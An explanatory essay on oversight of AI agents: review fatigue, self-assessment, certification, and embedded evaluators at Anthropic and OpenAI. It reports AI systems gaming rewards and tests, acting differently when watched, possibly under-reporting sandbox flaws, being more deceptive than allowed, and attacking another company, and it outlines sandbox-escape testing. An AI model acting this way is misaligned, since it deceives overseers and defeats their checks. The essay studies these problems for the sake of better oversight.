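Checks take time and attention, and too many can make each one less effective. In Anthropic's study, testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate is reasonable, but users then have little reason to read the next prompt carefully.

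A rough calculation shows when a manual check is worth the time. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and the damage would take 1,000 minutes to repair. The expected repair time is then one minute per command. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of dangerous commands saves about 8 seconds of repair per command, so a review that takes longer than that loses time overall. A classifier that catches 89% saves about 53 seconds.

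Anthropic accepted more misses from its two-stage classifier because it raises far fewer false alarms. Suppose again that one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 100,000 actions, the fast filter alone would stop about 93 of the 100 dangerous ones, but also nearly 8,500 harmless ones, so only about 1% of its alarms would be correct. With both stages, the classifier would stop 83 dangerous actions and about 400 harmless ones, so 17% of its alarms would be correct. A false alarm also does less damage because it doesn't end the session, and the agent can usually find another route.

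Asking for help also has diminishing returns. In a simulation by Feliren and colleagues, a navigation agent succeeded on 71.2% of routes without help.

| Ask rate | Routes completed | Gain per extra point of asking |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 71.2% | – |
| 6.4% | 76.9% | 0.9 points |
| 32.3% | 91.1% | 0.5 points |
| 68.7% | 98.8% | 0.2 points |

The helper in this simulation always knew the right move, so a real person would produce smaller gains. Whether the last 7.7 points are worth doubling the number of questions depends on how much harm a wrong turn does, and they probably aren't worth it for a delivery robot that can turn around.

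An overseer can also change what people review. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections must reflect preferences rather than errors, but people seem to examine a plan more closely than a command. Having reviewers approve a few plans, with automatic limits on individual actions, would probably use their attention better than hundreds of prompts. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves.

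## Institutional checks: who certifies fitness

Technical checks can stop a single bad action, but somebody has to decide what kinds of work an agent may do. In risky human jobs, an institution usually makes that decision. A surgeon who feels ready to operate still has to pass examinations that other people mark, and an airline pilot has to fly with an examiner.

### Why professions don't rely on self-assessment

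In *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared with Observed Measures of Competence* (2006), Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues reviewed 17 studies, selected from 725 articles, that compared doctors' ratings of themselves with an outside measure, such as an examination or an observer's score. Of the 20 comparisons in these studies, seven showed a positive relationship and 13 showed little relationship, none, or an inverse one. Several of the studies found that self-ratings were least accurate among the least skilled doctors and the most confident ones.

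*Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) measures how strong the relationship is, which a count like this doesn't show. It combines 22 meta-analyses covering academic ability, intelligence, language, medicine, sport and work. The average correlation between self-rating and measured performance was 0.29, and individual meta-analyses ranged from 0.09 to 0.63.

A correlation of 0.29 between self-ratings and skill is useful but weak. If both follow bell curves, then of two people picked at random, the one with the higher self-rating is the more skilled about 59% of the time. A medical board that turned away the tenth of candidates who rated themselves lowest would catch only about 21% of the weakest tenth, compared with 10% if it chose at random.

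Zell and Krizan found that people judged themselves more accurately when the question was specific and the task was objective, familiar or simple. People were fairly accurate about their language skills and least accurate about their non-verbal skills. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *You're Not Always as Capable as You Think*, Zell and Krizan attribute this to feedback. People can usually tell whether a listener understands them, but they are rarely told that they misread a facial expression. Yax and colleagues found something similar in the language models they trained, whose confidence tracked accuracy only on material close to their training data.

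*Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise* (Fraundorf, Caddick and colleagues, 2023) explains that feedback matters so much because people can't directly inspect how good their knowledge is. They infer it from clues that work reasonably well in many situations but have systematic biases. Other people sometimes have better clues. *Flawed Self-Assessment*, a 2004 review of research on health, education and work, notes that their predictions of how someone will do can be more accurate than that person's own.

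The best-known finding in this area is the Dunning–Kruger effect. In 1999 Justin Kruger and David Dunning gave students tests of logic, grammar and humour. Those in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning argued that people need the same skill to do a task well and to see that they have done it badly.

Critics, including Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski, argue that much of the pattern is statistical. Suppose the average person places themselves at the 65th percentile, and that self-placement rises by only 0.3 points for each point of actual rank. The bottom quarter, whose average rank is 12.5, will then place itself at about the 54th percentile, and the top quarter, whose average rank is 87.5, at about the 76th. The bottom quarter overestimates itself by about 41 points and the top quarter underestimates itself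 by about 11, even though everyone's self-placement follows the same rule and nobody is unusually bad at seeing their own faults.

The dispute matters for training people, but much less for licensing them. On either account, a board that passed every candidate who claimed to be above average would pass most of the bottom quarter.

Professions still use self-assessment. A licensed family doctor decides many times a day, without an examiner watching, whether to treat a patient or refer them to a specialist. The licence limits which decisions the doctor can make alone, and the regulator can later revoke it based on the doctor's record of complaints and outcomes.

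### A manufacturer that helped to certify its own aircraft

An outside authority can leave much of its work to insiders. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for example, lets aircraft makers appoint some of their own employees to check compliance on its behalf, because the FAA has limited staff and the company's engineers know the aircraft best.

Boeing used this system for the 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that it was too high. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published its final report on the aircraft's certification in September 2020.

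According to the committee, Boeing already had a warning from a simulator test in 2012. One of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no sign that they told the agency.

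These employees worked for one organisation and reported to another. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also described cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own technical experts, so outside review was not enough either.

The case shows how a certifier can lack information that people inside the company have. It doesn't show that delegated certification usually fails, since the same system has approved many aircraft that fly safely. An AI developer is in a similar position to Boeing, because it knows more about its model than anyone else and loses money if the model isn't released.

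### Where the comparison with AI holds

In one way AI systems are much easier to examine than people. A developer can run 3,000 copies of an agent on 3,000 tasks, far more than a medical board could set one candidate. If the runs are independent and none fails, the rule of three puts the failure rate below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. The result also applies to every copy with the same model, tools and instructions, whereas one surgeon's pass is little evidence of the next surgeon's fitness.

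A missed fault is more harmful in a model than in a doctor, because every copy of the model shares it. If one doctor in 1,000 has a certain dangerous gap in their knowledge, about ten doctors in a health service of 10,000 have it. If a model has the gap, all of its copies may meet the situation that exposes it in the same week.

Repetition also can't fix a test that differs from real use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, among the limits of testing a finished model. Surgeons also know when they are being examined, but they can't easily fake a skill. A model that can recognise a test could show restraint that it wouldn't show in real use, and 3,000 such tests would be no more informative than a few.

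Testing can also be dangerous. The incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July happened in a test environment run by an outside company, so outsourcing the test had not made it safer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists practices the company has since asked outside testers to follow. Testers should confirm that each challenge can be solved, because agents look for other routes when it can't. They should also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment that may turn out to be false.

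### A model as its own examiner

Developers increasingly use models to build and run the tests used to evaluate those same models. Anthropic disclosed in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that staff had used the model extensively to debug the software for its own evaluations and analyse the results, partly because they were short of time. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could in principle influence the tools meant to measure it, but did not think this had created a significant risk.

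Even without a hidden plan, a model that fixes a broken test has to decide what the right answer should have been, and it may decide that its own answer was right. The experiments on self-attribution showed that models can be more lenient towards work presented as their own.

Some uses are safer than others because a person can check the result. Anthropic recommends, for example, that outside testers have the model under test attack its own sandbox, the sealed computing environment meant to contain it. The model first looks for weaknesses in the configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. Anthropic says people should supervise the test closely and run it without an internet connection, ideally inside a second sandbox.

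An engineer can test any way out of the sandbox that the model reports, but has no similar way to check a report that it found none. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the sandbox has a flaw, and that the model would find and report such a flaw 80% of the time. A clean report then lowers the chance of a flaw to about 5%. If the model found as many flaws but reported only half of them, a clean report would lower the chance only to 13%. The exercise is therefore worth running to find flaws, but a clean report shouldn't count for much in a decision to remove other safeguards.

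Using a different model as the examiner reduces this problem, but the examiner may defer to the model it examines. One Claude monitor did so when it read Mythos 5's claims about a simulation.

### A developer as judge of its own model

Developers know more about a model than anyone else and can test it while it is still in training. They can also decide not to release it. In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

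This refusal is better evidence about OpenAI's internal review than an approval would have been. Any developer would like to announce that its model passed, so an approval doesn't show whether the review was strict. A refusal gives up revenue and invites bad publicity. But one refusal doesn't show how many unfit models the same review has approved, and outsiders can't calculate an error rate from the cases a company chooses to disclose.

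Anthropic has described similar decisions about training. In February 2026, it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model began addressing notes to a "reviewer" nobody had mentioned and adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and, during that time, flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as tasks the model could cheat on.

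The same account shows how internal review can fail. Anthropic was producing new environments faster than it could vet them, and a person had to rule on each one that the automated monitors flagged. Reviewers wrongly dismissed some flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

A developer can also reach a defensible conclusion but describe it too reassuringly. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version of the same report. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded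 two. METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

The two phrases describe nearly the same number. Without an outsider who could read both versions, the public would not have known how close the estimate was to the threshold.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic

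Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, METR had a small team inside Anthropic, which put in roughly the hours of 2.5 full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on staffing, computing power and the performance of released and unreleased models. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method.

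Even METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic could also redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the material could help other AI developers move faster.

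METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and to state whether a finding depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know what METR concluded and roughly where the gaps are, but they can't check most of the reasoning. They have to trust METR, which is still better than having to trust only Anthropic.

METR has used this position to disagree with Anthropic. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of the section of Anthropic's February risk report on AI automating research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic planned changes in response, and METR issued an updated review to cover them. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models had been low, but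 thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

That split verdict is informative because a developer could easily confuse the two judgements. A model can pose little danger today and still have reached the point at which the developer had promised to be more careful.

In October Anthropic went further and began giving a METR team "employee-like access" (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The company argues that it can't publish all safety-relevant material because some would help attackers or competitors, so it shows the material to evaluators who can publish their conclusions. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish.

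### Outside assessors at OpenAI

In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators similar access. On November 16 the company announced agreements with four organisations, which it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

- Apollo Research is assessing whether models might covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. A second assessment would test the company's monitors.
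- Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests to find out how well they detect deception, manipulation and cheating.
- Goodfire is studying what happens inside the models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

All four start with a limited scope. For example, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. Of the four, this pilot comes closest to examining the examiner, because it assesses the internal tests OpenAI relies on when it decides whether a model is fit for release.

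*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) and the statements collected in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describe the terms for Apollo Research in some detail. The table compares these terms with those of METR's assessment at Anthropic between August and October.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | About 2.5 full-time people | 6 people |
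| Length | 11 weeks | 4 months |
| Contact with staff | About 15 interviews | Free only with pre-approved staff |
| Redaction | Company may redact any non-public information | Company may request redaction of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Disclosure of limits | May disclose redactions and whether findings depend on them | May explain how redactions and other limits affect its conclusions |

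Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo would need to find the gap in the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm it formally. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could disclose the refusal and how it limits the conclusions, but it couldn't repeat what the engineer had said.

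The rule has a reasonable purpose, since an employee may be mistaken or repeating a rumour. It also gives the company a say over the kind of evidence missing in the Boeing case, where people inside Boeing knew about a test that the authority did not know about.

Critics think the programme falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal chat. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx is concerned because employees are the people who can tell an outsider what to look for.

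OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Mowshowitz thinks that the four assessors are good choices with worthwhile projects, but that the arrangement does not keep the September promise.

*Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a warning from Nightingale's researchers that the limits might keep Apollo from reaching a definite finding. One of Apollo's four questions is whether models have tried to subvert their developers during internal use. An assessor could confirm this with one good example, but would need to see nearly all of the internal use to rule it out. Restricted access therefore makes a reassuring conclusion harder to support than an alarming one, and readers should be wary if a narrow assessment ends in broad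 reassurance.

The programmes still go further than earlier outside testing. Until recently, outside testers often received only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research argues that such tests could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the software company Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

### Whether the assessors are independent

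An assessor who works inside a company depends on it for access. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that METR is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR is also small, and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has inside the company.

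Gyges wrote in September, before METR published its two November reports. Those reports answer part of the criticism, because an assessor that defers to its host would be unlikely to announce that the host may have crossed a warning threshold, but they don't answer the point about authority. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. But a bank can't dismiss its supervisor, and the supervisor can order the bank to change course, while METR can only publish its findings.

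An evaluator's independence also depends on how it is funded. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, although it accepted free use of the company's models, which it used mostly for data analysis. Anthropic's own criteria say that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Financial independence is harder to arrange for larger programmes. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses deploy AI, so it has a commercial interest in the technology being judged fit for use. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

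According to a report that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down, which is some evidence that it wanted to stay separate. But Mowshowitz thinks that Goodfire's work resembles contract work for OpenAI more than an outside assessment, and that its main readers will be OpenAI's staff.

The best evidence on whether payment corrupts assessors comes from environmental auditing. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment with polluting factories in Gujarat, India. Under the normal system, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit, when the true readings were often above it.

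The researchers chose a group of factories at random, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the auditors' measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely than auditors at the other factories to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories in the group then cut their pollution.

The theory of confidence gates predicts this cluster of readings just below the limit when an agent wants approval, but here the distorted reports came from an outsider. A third party adds little if its income depends on the verdict. The remedy in Gujarat combined several changes, so the experiment doesn't show how much each one contributed, and a pollution reading is far easier to repeat than a judgement about a model's alignment. AI companies could still copy parts of the remedy by paying into a common fund and having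 somebody else choose the assessor and pay a second team to repeat part of the work. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which address the narrower risk that an assessor hopes for a job or contract with the company afterwards.

A rival developer could also judge a model, since it doesn't depend on the goodwill of the company that built it. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI's o3 tested as better aligned than a Claude model, so the results didn't simply favor each tester's own models. Anthropic argued for sharing findings because a single team can't explore all the possible tests. Rivals know how such models fail, but they could also be lenient with each other if both expect to be tested again.

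### Certification in law

The EU's AI Act provides for both self-certification and certification by an outsider. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and education, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products.

For most of the listed uses, the developer checks its own quality management and technical documentation against the Act, signs a declaration and puts the system on the market without outside approval. This route is called internal control. The main exception among the listed uses is biometrics, such as remote identification of faces. Developers of these systems can choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body if they have fully applied recognised technical standards. Otherwise they need a notified body, which is an independent organisation that a member state has designated.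 AI inside products such as medical devices goes through the checks that already exist for those products, which often involve a notified body.

A certificate from a notified body for one of the listed uses lasts at most four years, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment. These rules suit a system that rarely changes. If an agent's developer replaces its model every few months, how often the agent needs a new assessment depends on which changes count as substantial.

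In 2026 the EU's institutions agreed to delay these rules. They now apply to the listed uses from December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026, and to AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028 instead of August 2, 2027. An ordinary coding agent usually falls into neither group, even if it could do a lot of damage to a database. The Act requires developers of high-risk systems to declare how accurate those systems are, but it has no specific requirement about whether a system can predict when it is likely to fail.

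The Act treats the large models behind many agents separately. Developers of the most capable ones must evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate such a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and to restrict the model's sale. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike in the embedded programmes, the developer can't lawfully refuse access. However, the Commission acts after a model is on the market and doesn't certify it beforehand.

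The United States has chosen a formally voluntary system. An executive order of June 2026 called for a framework under which developers give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaims any licensing requirement. In the same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, which returned on July 1. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that these measures amount to licensing in practice. Under such a system, a developer can't easily know in advance what standard its model has to meet, as it could with an ordinary licensing examination.

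### Certificates for a level of autonomy

Most of these arrangements judge a model or a company. A person who wants to connect an agent to a payment system faces the narrower question of how much that agent should do alone. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes an answer, defining five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator directs the work throughout, an approver is consulted only at risky or blocked steps, and an observer can do little more than watch and stop the agent.

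One proposal is for an outside body to issue autonomy certificates. A developer would submit evidence that its agent behaves safely at a given level of autonomy, and the body would test this and certify a maximum level. The certificate would apply only to a specific combination of model, instructions, tools and setting. An agent might qualify to sort bug reports with the user as an observer, but to change live code only with the user as an approver.

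Certification has a clear advantage over a confidence gate because the agent's opinion of itself doesn't set the limit. Tying the certificate to a setting also guards against trusting a record from a small test inbox when the real inbox is much larger.

Frequent updates would make such certificates hard to issue, though not impossible. Suppose the body requires 3,000 clean runs for each version. If a run takes five minutes, 100 copies working in parallel could finish in about two and a half hours. But if a person needs ten minutes to check each result, checking them all takes about 500 hours. The main constraint would be the supply of realistic tasks whose outcomes someone can verify quickly.

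A certificate also can't cover every part of fitness to act. An outside body can test in advance an agent's ability and how often it exceeds limits like those its users are likely to set. But some questions arise only once the agent is at work, such as whether a particular customer has authorised a refund, or whether the database called "staging" at a new company is the live one.

Someone therefore has to keep monitoring an agent after certification, as medical boards monitor doctors by investigating complaints. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, catalogues obstacles and open questions. A certifying body would need companies that use an agent to report its failures, including those that embarrass them, and would need the power to lower the agent's level while it investigates.
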